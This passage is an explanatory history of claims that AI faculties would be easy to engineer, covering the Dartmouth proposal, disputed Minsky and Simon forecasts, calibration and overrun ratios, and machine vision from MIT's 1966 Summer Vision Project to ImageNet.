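# Claims That a Mental Faculty Would Be Easy to Engineer, and How They Turned Out

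## The claims and the terms needed to judge them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence when people do it. Researchers have been estimating how hard that would be since the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name. In August of that year, four men asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to fund a summer of joint work at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy taught mathematics there, Marvin Minsky held a fellowship at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester had designed IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had developed the statistical theory of information. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months trying to get machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems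 that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in that time.

The plan rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. Part of this was already fairly well established. A general-purpose computer can imitate any machine whose workings someone can write down, so a complete description of an ability would be nearly as good as a program for it. It was still unknown whether anyone could write such descriptions. The four speculated, for instance, that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but added that nobody had stated this idea precisely or worked out examples. The conjecture also set no date, so it could be true even if the summer's work produced nothing.

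The summer did not go to plan. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006) that the foundation gave only half the money requested (the award was $7,500, according to Philanthropy Roundtable) and that the participants kept to their own research and came at different times. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who stayed a few days, were the stars, with a program they had brought with them that proved theorems in logic. McCarthy had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI, but none came, and fifty years later he still thought reaching it would take new ideas. In a retrospective for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, Hertog (2026) quotes another participant, Ray Solomonoff, who believed McCarthy had expected the group to "get something really going" by the end.

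Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to set hindsight aside and concluded that the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. The four people who wrote it were as expert as anyone could be in a field that did not exist yet, and some of them had built working machines, so they knew first-hand what computers could do. They had broken the problem into parts and knew that trying every possible answer in turn was too slow. Logic and information theory had advanced quickly, and computers were already doing mathematics that had required highly skilled people. Nobody had a strong reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence, which a child can do, would be much harder for a machine.

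There were grounds for doubt even then. Philosophers had long pointed out the mind's complexities, and the IBM 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected such a machine to match a person was assuming that most of the brain's processing was waste. Armstrong and his co-authors wished that the text had admitted more uncertainty about which parts would be hard. That criticism fits the jointly written opening pages better than the whole typescript, because Rochester wrote in his own section that it was not clear "how many years or generations it would take" to get originality out of a machine. Armstrong and his co-authors also wrote in 2014 that nobody had completed any of the tasks "even today", but language models have since made much of that verdict out of date.

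### Four forms of the claim

A cognitive faculty is a broad mental ability, such as seeing, translating or everyday reasoning. A task is narrower: one thing done under set conditions. Much of the trouble in this history comes from assuming that a program that succeeds at a task is close to having the faculty. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, describes a well-known case in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). Terry Winograd's 1971 program SHRDLU answered typed English questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks, resolving pronouns and flagging ambiguities. Researchers expected its techniques to lead to general language understanding, but that did not happen. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the program's famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable, even within its simulated world.

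The claimed difficulty of a faculty is the time, labour or number of new ideas that a forecaster said it would need. Its actual difficulty is what it did need, judged by a stated test. A claim that a faculty will be easy can be about any of these quantities, and the different kinds of claim fail in different ways.

People remember the claims that came with a date. Simon declared in 1960 that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*. That forecast fell due by 1985 at the latest. The Dartmouth typescript contains a smaller forecast from Minsky, for a design rather than a working program. He hoped that by summer 1956 his model of a machine with an internal picture of its surroundings would be "fairly close to the stage of programming". (Hertog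 attributes the sentence to McCarthy, but it appears in Minsky's section.)

A project plan is a conditional forecast that a certain result will follow if certain people do certain work. The Dartmouth proposal as a whole is a forecast of this kind. When Armstrong and his co-authors posted their analysis to a forum as *AI prediction case study 1*, a reader commented that the proposal had a scope, an effort and a schedule, and so resembled an industrial project estimate more than an ordinary prediction. The reader suggested comparing it with other ambitious scientific and industrial projects. This seems right, but it means that a plan can go untested because nobody carries it out. By McCarthy's account, ten people never worked together for two months, so strictly speaking neither the condition nor the predicted result was met. Only decades of later work showed that the underlying estimate was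 far too low.

Other claims state an amount of labour but no date. Doug Lenat, who began the Cyc project in the 1980s to give a computer everyday knowledge, estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. That could mean ten years for 200 people or a century for 20. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that imitate specialists, measured the labour in rules and estimated that a few hundred well-chosen ones would match a professional's decisions. The computer maker DEC had a program of this kind, XCON, which worked out how to configure customers' orders and started with 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But Communications of the ACM reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. An estimate that counts only the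 initial rules leaves out this maintenance.

Finally, someone may claim that no new idea is needed, only more effort or better equipment. In 1983 the US military research agency DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative on the assumption that existing methods for vision, language and expert reasoning would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. The Dartmouth group had allowed that their computers might be too slow and small for many higher functions of the brain, but thought the main obstacle was that people could not yet write programs that made full use of the machines. That is a weaker claim than DARPA's, since writing such programs might take new ideas.

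This last form deserves more suspicion than the others. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish grind, where hard work and resources will reliably reach the goal, from insight, where the goal needs a new idea. Managers can estimate grind quite well. As an example of insight, Armstrong and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unsolved since the nineteenth century, and asked how anyone would predict its solution. A date for a faculty is therefore only as reliable as the argument that grind will be enough, and forecasters often leave that argument unstated.

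### Optimism, overconfidence and calibration

Optimism means expecting a faculty sooner than it arrives, and pessimism means expecting it later. Overconfidence, a separate fault, means stating more certainty than one's record of being right supports. Someone who gives a faculty a 60 percent chance of arriving within ten years, when it takes twelve, was optimistic but left a 40 percent chance that it would not arrive by then. Rochester expected machine originality to come eventually but said he did not know when, so he was not overconfident about the timing.

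A reader can detect overconfidence by checking calibration, the match between stated certainty and the share of forecasts that come true. Suppose a researcher makes ten forecasts and gives each a 90 percent chance. If the researcher is well calibrated, about nine should come true. If only six do, the stated certainty exceeds the success rate by 30 percentage points. Bad luck could explain this, but if each forecast really had a 90 percent chance and the ten were independent, six or fewer would come true only about 1.3 percent of the time. Independence is a strong assumption for AI forecasts, though. Ten forecasts that all rest on the belief that written rules can capture language will tend to fail together, and should then count as closer to one large error than to ten small ones.

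This arithmetic is the same whether the forecasts are optimistic or pessimistic. If the ten were of the form "a machine will do this within ten years", the four misses are late arrivals, and the researcher was too optimistic in those cases as well as overconfident. If they were of the form "no machine will do this within ten years", the misses are early arrivals, and the researcher was too pessimistic but exactly as overconfident. A confident "never" is bolder still, because a single machine at any later time refutes it. It is also safer for the forecaster's reputation, because it has no deadline at which people can see that it failed.

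Psychologists use "overconfidence" for several things. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* separates overestimating one's own performance, wrongly ranking oneself above others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Calibration concerns only the last, which is the most persistent. People often underestimate how well they did on easy tasks, but they are seldom too unsure of their beliefs. When researchers ask for a range that is 90 percent likely to contain some number, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the true figure less than half the time.

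Experts forecasting real events do better than that, though still not well. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s, told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events that political experts gave a 90 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book that Tetlock co-wrote, his earlier study of 82,361 predictions by 284 experts found that about 27 percent of the "sure things" failed to happen, and about 15 percent of the events given little or no chance did happen. These forecasts were mostly about politics and economics, so checking whether AI researchers share the pattern requires surveys and databases of AI forecasts.

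### The main approaches to AI, and its winters

Whether a faculty needed a new idea depends on which ideas eventually worked, and researchers have favoured different ideas at different times. From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, they mostly worked on symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and rules and the machine manipulates them. Newell and Simon's theorem prover worked this way, as did the expert systems of the 1980s, such as XCON, whose rules came from interviews with specialists.

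In machine learning, a procedure fits a program's behaviour to data, so nobody has to write that behaviour by hand. For example, the procedure can adjust a spam filter until its classifications mostly match the labels people have given to a set of messages. The approach has roots in the 1950s. In the 1980s and 1990s, its researchers often avoided the name AI, which had become associated with symbolic work. By the mid-2010s, machine learning was the dominant approach to AI.

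A neural network is a machine-learning system made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, with connections of adjustable strength between them. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. Minsky helped build a simple learning machine of this general type in 1950, though its method of adjustment was cruder. Symbolic AI later displaced most such work, but research on neural networks revived in the 2010s under the name deep learning, with larger networks, more data and faster computers.

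A language model is a large neural network that learns to predict text, one fragment at a time. These models became prominent around 2020 and are the basis of most current AI systems, including many that also handle images or operate a computer.

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall after high expectations fail. The phrase was in use by 1984, when Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case to a conference of AI researchers. In it, within five years the military's autonomous vehicles would fail, the start-ups would collapse, and everyone would rename their projects to avoid the stigma. He noted that some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. McDermott called the scenario unlikely, but it was largely happening by the end of the decade. DARPA gave up its self-driving land vehicle at the end of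 1987, the market for expert systems shrank, and by 2010 printed references to AI had dropped to less than a third of their peak.

Many accounts add an earlier winter, from 1974 to 1980, and blame a hostile report that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for a British research council in 1973. Haigh disputes this in Communications of the ACM. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership is a poor measure of funding, and Haigh grants that the few large laboratories that depended on military money may have suffered, but the growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. In any case, a winter is weak evidence about actual difficulty. Later developments drew on work at Carnegie Mellon University that DARPA had funded through the vehicle project it abandoned.

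### Which claims to score

Five faculties have a long enough record of claims to be worth scoring: seeing, translating, common sense, playing games at champion level, and consciousness. Claims about games are the easiest to judge, because a chess match has a winner. Vision and translation have tests, though people disagree about which ones matter. Common sense is harder to test, and consciousness has no agreed test, so people may dispute whether even a clear prediction about it has come true.

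Claims that a faculty would be hard or impossible to engineer need scoring on the same terms. Famous forecasts are a biased sample because people like to retell the failures, which in AI are mostly broken promises. A reader who knew only those promises would learn to add decades to every estimate and could not tell when this correction had gone too far. The neglect of neural networks is an example. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook gave them two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to build learning programs from random networks had met with any success. This was a defensible summary of the past but a bad guide to where progress would come from.

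Critics of AI also had a mixed record. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and Armstrong and colleagues credit him with correctly disagreeing with the experts. Dreyfus also claimed that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language, which language models now handle routinely.

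## How to establish what was claimed and when it came true

Famous forecasts usually reach readers second-hand, often shortened and sometimes with the wrong date. In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many published AI forecasts to their original sources and often found discrepancies. Scoring a claim therefore starts with the text, and the steps go in this order:

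1. Find the original text.
2. Read the passage around it.
3. Extract the part that could prove false.
4. Note the date, the certainty the forecaster stated, and any conditions, such as funding or staff.
5. Fix a resolution criterion, the test that decides whether the claim has come true.
6. Compute the result.

Two of the best-known quotations in the history of AI show how much can go wrong in the first two steps.

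### Minsky's "three to eight years"

On 20 November 1970, Life magazine published Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that used a camera and a computer to find its way around rooms. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within a few months it would teach itself to genius level. Writers still use the quotation as evidence of early hype. Armstrong and colleagues cite the article for the view that AI was imminent, and a web page called *This week in The History of AI* repeats Minsky's words but misnames the robot "Shakey the Dog".

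Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser collected the testimony, much of it from two histories of the field. Daniel Crevier reports that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Pamela McCorduck quotes Bert Raphael, one of Shakey's builders, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach. Raphael said the laboratory was changing computers throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything, yet Darrach wrote as if he had followed the robot down the hall. He also said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

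The article also contains plain errors. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that with the right equipment Shakey could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth. Crevier judged that Shakey could barely negotiate straight corridors.

Some evidence supports Darrach. He described Shakey pushing a ramp against a platform, rolling up it and knocking a block to the floor, and the robot did do this. *1967 – "Shakey"*, a page on the robot-history site cyberneticzoo, dates the feat to 7 October 1969. According to the page's summary of a 1976 book by Raphael, the team replaced practically everything except the vehicle between late 1969 and the end of 1971. That fits Raphael's complaint about the visit. Darrach may have turned a film or a description into an eyewitness scene, which is bad reporting but not the same as inventing a forecast.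 He also wrote that he had checked Minsky's timetable with other researchers, many of whom found it somewhat wishful and said "give us 15 years", though this too rests on Darrach's word.

Minsky's denials are not conclusive either. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the letter. Minsky said in 1997 that he had believed in "realism", meaning John McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that remark is from 1981. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people unconsciously edit their memories of failed predictions, and recommend judging only what the forecaster wrote at the time. Minsky tended to remember his own forecasts in ways that made him look good. In a later interview, he recalled telling the makers of the film *2001* that computers of that year would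 speak clearly but probably not understand what they were saying, and added that this had turned out to be true.

On balance, the quotation is too doubtful to score as Minsky's, and it isn't needed because he made a similar claim in print in 1967. He wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline for that claim was between 1992 and 1997. Scoring the Life version instead would make the deadline at least 14 years earlier.

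Quotations also change as people repeat them. According to Darrach, Minsky said that if people are lucky, the machines might decide to keep them as pets. In American Heritage (2001), this seems to have become a forecast that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets", attached to Minsky's 1967 text.

### Simon's "any work that a man can do"

Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". But that sentence opens with "Technologically", and the next opens with "Economically". Simon was explaining how people and machines would divide the work, which he thought comparative advantage would determine.

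Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, illustrates comparative advantage with two people, one of whom is better at both management and secretarial work. It can still make sense to give the weaker worker all the secretarial work if the stronger one's lead is greater in management. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as some manual work and operating earth-moving equipment, and also in face-to-face services and some open-ended problem solving.

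Simon made a technical claim, that by 1980 machines would be able to do any human job, and an economic claim about which jobs people would keep. The two are compatible because people can have a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything, as the weaker worker does in Langlois's example. The passage therefore does not quite support Muehlhauser's conclusion that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI. The technical claim is as bold as the quotation suggests, and it failed. The economic claim did much better. Langlois, an economist, judged in 2002 that the predictions in Simon's 1960 essay held up remarkably well. Anyone who reads only the quoted sentence sees just the technical claim, and could easily mistake it for a forecast that nobody would have a job.

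The deadline has also changed in retelling. American Heritage gives it as 1985 and dates the forecast to around 1967, but twenty years from 1960 is 1980. The later deadline may come from the essay's subject, the corporation of 1985.

### Dates, certainty and conditions

Some claims set no deadline, so no one can judge whether they came true on time. In a 1957 talk Simon said that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He set a ten-year limit on other predictions in the same talk, including a computer chess champion, so only those can be scored. At a panel discussion in 1961 Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Laboratories, replied: "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Minsky also said that year that machines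 "may" surpass people in general intelligence within our lifetime, and because he said "may", hardly any outcome could have proved him wrong.

When a claim is vague, Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable version that could turn out to be false. Readers may be tempted to overstate an opponent's claim and understate a friend's. Their example is Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This could be true even if a program beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it rules out almost nothing as a forecast, although it sounds like a proof that AI is impossible.

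The British mathematician I. J. Good was much more careful about uncertainty than Simon or Minsky. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That is about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1988. His guess applied only "if it is done during the next 100 years", which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not.

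The condition affects how the prediction should be scored. Good did not say how sure he was of the range, but suppose he gave the machine a 60 percent chance of arriving within a century and, if it did, an 80 percent chance of arriving between 1972 and 1988. The chance of its arriving in those years would then be 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. On those figures, its absence in 1989 would not show that he was overconfident, although his central date was far too early.

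In 1962 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would arrive in 1978, at a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or roughly $50 million to $5 billion. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that within the twentieth century someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. By 1970 his date for such a machine was 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 guess. Part of the shift may come from a change of target, since a useful artificial brain need not be ultraintelligent. But the targets were not far apart, because in 1959 Good had expected no artificial brain to be really useful until it was close to being able to design a better one.

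A range can also be too wide to be informative. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years". He was more informative when he said the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He was joking, but he meant that new ideas had to come before large-scale effort, so a government that supplied only money would not have tested his forecast.

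### Choosing the test

A scorer can choose from roughly four kinds of test. A staged demonstration, such as Shakey's use of the ramp, shows that a machine can do the thing at all. It gives the earliest defensible date for when a claim came true, and it suits a claim that something is impossible, because one genuine success refutes it. But the builders choose the room, the objects and the task, so Shakey's success with the ramp doesn't show how it would manage in a cluttered kitchen.

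A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method. Anyone can repeat it and use it to compare systems built years apart, so it is the easiest test to apply without argument. But it covers only what its makers thought to include, and developers who aim at the score can raise it without giving the machine the broader faculty.

Expert level means doing as well as skilled people. Forecasters often promise this, so the scorer need not invent a pass mark, but must still specify which experts, on which cases, and with how much time. A system that beats one tired doctor on one disease falls far short of what Fortune described in 1984, when it imagined specialists pooling their knowledge in a program superior to any doctor.

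Ordinary use means that people rely on the system without its builders' help. This criterion tests cost and reliability, which the other criteria can miss, and it matters most to someone deciding what to plan for. But ordinary use also depends on prices, laws and habits, so it may come years after the ability does. It also doesn't prove that a system has broad abilities. DEC relied on XCON every day to configure orders, which was all XCON could do.

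Where possible, the forecaster's own words should decide which of these tests applies. Simon's phrase "any work that a man can do" describes ability, so expert level fits it better than ordinary use. In 1957 he also predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, which makes critics' acceptance the test. If the words fit more than one test, giving a result for each is better than picking one without saying so.

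Who applies the test also matters. Armstrong and colleagues took the predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in a 1999 book, split them into 172 statements, and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers were to count a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, and to consider whether it would have been useful to someone planning in 1999. Of their 531 assessments, about 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true", 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct (94 percent), or 127 of 147 in another count. The lists differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap between 42 and 94 percent is a good reason not to let forecasters assess their own predictions. Independent judges also disagree to some extent. A separate group of volunteers, working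 without random order or blinding, rated 57 percent of the statements false or weakly false.

### The overrun ratio

The overrun ratio compares how long a thing took with how long the forecaster said it would take:

overrun ratio = (year of fulfilment − year of claim) ÷ (year predicted − year of claim)

A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, a ratio above 1 means it was too optimistic, and a ratio below 1 means it was too pessimistic. Suppose that in 1980 someone predicts that machines will understand speech by 1990. In 1995 a machine passes a narrow test, with a small vocabulary and a quiet room, so the ratio by that criterion is 15 ÷ 10, or 1.5. If the criterion is instead that people rely on such machines in ordinary life, which happens in 2010, the ratio is 30 ÷ 10, or 3.0. A ratio therefore means very little unless its criterion is given. If the forecaster had said 2010 and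 the criterion was the narrow test, the ratio would be 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5.

Good's 1959 estimate allowed for multiplying or dividing by one and a half, which means he expected a ratio between 0.67 and 1.5. A lenient scorer might accept the language models of about 2020 as the first really useful artificial brains. They came some 61 years after the lecture, which gives a ratio of about 3, twice Good's upper limit. A stricter test would give a higher ratio.

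"Within twenty years" sets a deadline, so a ratio of 0.5 shows only that the claim came true with time to spare, not that the forecaster was a pessimist. Very short plans can produce enormous ratios. If a plan allows one summer, as a 1966 memo on machine vision did, and the work takes 25 years, the ratio is about 100, which would dominate any arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean also fails to treat early and late outcomes equally. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 are errors of the same size in opposite directions, yet their arithmetic mean is 1.25. Their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 1, so the two errors cancel as they should.

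A claim of "never" has no predicted year, so it has no ratio. A scorer can record only whether it has been refuted yet, and if so when. A claim that is not yet due has no final ratio either, unless it comes true early. In 1984 Nils Nilsson, who had also worked on Shakey, wrote that many AI scientists thought machines were bound to catch up with the human mind and overtake it, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty". A sceptical reader quoted the line in a letter to a magazine published by the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The twenty years ended in 2004, but the claim is not due until the fifty years end in 2034.

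An overdue claim that is still unfulfilled gives a lower limit for the ratio. Machines cannot yet do every kind of physical work that people do, so Simon's technical claim of 1960 has a ratio of at least 66 ÷ 20, or 3.3, and this minimum rises every year. Leaving such claims out of an average because they have no final ratio would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, since the claims with the longest overruns are the most likely to remain unfulfilled.

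A plan that never received the money and staff requested for it, as at Dartmouth, should be recorded as "untested". But only conditions stated in the original text count. A forecaster who gave a date without conditions in 1970 cannot claim in 1985 that it depended on a bigger budget.

### The AI effect

Researchers have long complained of the "AI effect", in which people stop calling an ability intelligence once a machine has it. If the effect is real, forecasters can never be proved right, because the standard changes each time a machine meets it. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, observed that most people accept that computers do many things that would take thinking in a person, but dismiss this as "merely a superficial imitation" of human intelligence. Time's *The Mind in the Machine* suggested that as machines grow more sophisticated, people look for new distinctions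 between themselves and machines, as if to make sure of staying ahead.

The reply is that people were right to drop many early tests because they were poor proxies for the faculty they stood for. Chess is the usual example. Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck, in a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who understood the essence of great chess would understand the core of human intellect. But many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at other things, and plenty of brilliant people play badly. This was already visible in 1955, and it should have warned the researchers that a chess program might be good only at chess.

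Both sides have a point, and which one is right often depends on whether the objector names something a machine could fail to do. In 1984 a Fortune writer denied that expert systems had any special claim to "intelligence" because they lacked abilities such as learning and discerning patterns amid confusion. Those abilities can be tested, and later systems acquired them. An objector who calls every performance an imitation, whatever the machine does, has made no prediction that can be scored.

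An old claim should be scored by its own test, not by one proposed later. If Simon said that a computer would become chess champion, his claim came true when one did, even if everyone has since decided that chess reveals little about intelligence. Anyone who prefers a harder test should attach it to a new claim with its own date.

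## Scoring the claims about machine vision

The best-known claim that vision would be easy to engineer comes from *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a short memo dated 7 July 1966. In this plan for the AI group's summer workers at MIT, Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked there with Marvin Minsky, asked them to build "a significant part of a visual system" and hoped the result would be a landmark in pattern recognition. He chose the task partly because it divided into pieces that people could work on separately.

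### The Summer Vision Project

The programs would process a picture from an electronic camera in three steps. They would first split it into regions that were probably objects, regions that were probably background, and "chaos". Next they would describe each region by properties such as colour, texture, size and outline. Finally they would name the objects by matching these descriptions against a vocabulary of known objects. To recognise a cylinder, for instance, a program would look for one face with a smooth convex outline and another with two straight sides and two curved ones. People would write these object descriptions by hand, as rules that paired a pattern with an action.

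Papert's target for July was a system that could handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with plain faces and a uniform background. In August it would move on to busier backgrounds and surfaces, such as those of a cigarette pack with writing and coloured bands, and then to tools and cups. He divided the work into ten parts and assigned eleven people to them. One of them, Leslie Lamport, later came across *Summer Vision Programs*, a memo that seems to describe the code he wrote that summer. He did not remember the memo and thought it had no technical interest.

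Retellings have simplified the story. In the web comic xkcd's *Tasks*, Minsky gives a couple of undergraduates the summer to make a computer identify objects in a scene, and expects them to finish. The computer scientist Matthew Turk heard a different version from Minsky in a class. Turk's *50 years of computer vision* (2016) confirms that an undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, led the project, but says that Minsky's group wanted a fresh perspective and had one specific early system in mind, not object recognition in general.

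Minsky tended to remember his own forecasts too favorably, but the memo mostly supports him here. Papert wrote of "a" visual system, and his July goals are modest, but his August goals are not, since they include naming tools and cups against busy backgrounds. A program that can do this has solved a good part of everyday object recognition, and Papert seems to have thought this step might take weeks.

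### What MIT had built by 1973

Two years later, in spring 1968, the group demonstrated a computer that used a camera and a mechanical arm to locate blocks on a table, judge their sizes, and stack them into a tower or sort them into piles. In MIT Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see* (1968), Minsky declined to predict how far AI could go on existing ideas. He said that a problem sometimes seemed insurmountable until someone had a simple new idea that eliminated it.

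By the following year the group had a good explanation for the slow progress. In their *1968–1969 Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1969) called past attempts to analyse scenes "rather fruitless", with very few exceptions, and blamed a design that almost all of them shared. A typical program removed noise, sharpened the picture's features, extracted edges and corners, grouped these into objects, and then identified the objects. Each stage passed its mistakes on to the next. If each of the five stages were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). MIT's own system could recognise wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks, and Patrick Winston was completing a program that learned from examples and counterexamples what makes a group of blocks an arch.

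The group's remedy was to let later stages correct earlier ones. Arnold Griffith's program, for example, looked for lines cautiously, checked whether they formed reasonable shapes, and searched harder where one seemed to be missing. Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, aimed to extend this approach to a desk top littered with books, pens and telephones. They acknowledged that existing systems worked well only in scenes that were "artificially and geometrically clean", and that the group scarcely understood textures.

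Three years later they were more confident. In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, Minsky and Papert (1973) listed milestones for their military funder and wrote that they "would be surprised if any of them took as much as three years". One was for a machine with a camera and hands to follow a request in ordinary English to check an unfamiliar circuit board and replace a defective diode, and another was for it to make a cup of instant coffee. Their vision system could still deal only with flat-faced objects, so seven years later it could not handle the balls and cylinders of July 1966. The student planning the coffee-maker thought the system could easily be modified to handle real cups, but he proposed starting with flat-sided ones.

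This forecast can be scored because it has a deadline, June 1976, and the word "surprised" implies high confidence. The circuit-board task required unrestricted English, which machines could not handle well until the language models of about 2020. The forecast's overrun ratio is therefore at least 47 years ÷ 3 years, or about 16.

### Why it is hard to name a cup

A camera gives a program a grid of numbers, each recording the brightness of one small patch of the picture. That brightness depends on a surface's colour, its angle and the light falling on it, so a white cup in shadow can produce the same number as a grey cup in sunlight. The program has to work backwards from the numbers to the objects. Szeliski (2022), in *Computer Vision*, calls this an inverse problem, meaning that the picture alone does not contain enough information to determine the objects. The program must also use knowledge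 of what the world is usually like.

Lighting makes it hard to identify the edges of objects even in very simple scenes. In a picture of three dull white cubes under one lamp, Minsky and Papert traced changes in brightness to the cubes' outlines, a highlight, a reflection of one cube in another, a crack, a spot of dirt and the edges of shadows. A rule that treats every sharp change as the edge of an object will detect objects that aren't there, but a stricter rule will miss real edges, because the inner edges of an evenly coloured object are often faint.

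An object's shape in an image changes with viewpoint. A cup's rim is a circle from above and a narrow ellipse from the side, and its handle disappears when it points away from the camera. Objects can also hide parts of one another, which is called occlusion. If a pencil crosses in front of the cup, the program must work out that the two visible pieces of the cup belong together.

Cups also differ from one another. The rule "an open cylinder with a handle" excludes paper cups and includes saucepans. A programmer can add a rule for each exception, but just ten kinds of lighting, ten viewpoints, ten patterns of occlusion and ten shapes of cup produce 10,000 combinations.

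The MIT group understood most of this by 1969, and its plan to combine seeing with knowledge was sensible. But people still had to write the knowledge down, and they can't say how they recognise a cup. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, that abilities people find effortless are often the hardest to give a machine.

### Learned features and ImageNet

The approach that eventually worked replaced most of the hand-written rules with a convolutional neural network. The network slides many small filters across a picture, each responding to a particular pattern wherever it occurs, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Training sets the filters. The early layers typically come to respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to textures and parts of objects. The network learns how cups vary from thousands of labelled photographs, so nobody has to define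 a cup.

Yann LeCun and colleagues had already used a network of this kind to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. Researchers still lacked enough labelled pictures and computing power. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009, supplied the pictures. Li's team gathered millions of photographs from the internet and paid online workers to check what each one showed.

An annual contest used about 1.2 million of these photographs for training, in 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses about each test picture, and it counted as an error if none of them was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network they had trained for about a week on two graphics processors of the kind sold for video games. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the next-best entry. In 2015 a team from Microsoft won with 3.57 percent. The researcher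 Andrej Karpathy, after practising, had measured his own error rate at 5.1 percent.

The 2015 result showed that a machine could name ordinary objects in ordinary pictures. It did not show that machines saw better than people in general. Many of the categories were dog breeds, which most people cannot tell apart, and the contest asked for the name of one thing in each photograph, not a description of the scene. Machine vision first needed an insight, which existed by 1989, and then another 23 years of work before there were enough data and fast enough processors to use it. Neither the data nor the processors were available in 1966, so a larger team would not have rescued Papert's plan.

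### What the overrun ratio hides

If machines could first do in 2012 what Papert wanted by the end of August 1966, the work took 46 years instead of two months (1/6 of a year). The overrun ratio is then 46 ÷ (1/6), or 276. This figure is misleading, and it is probably the most extreme one that could be derived from a famous AI document.

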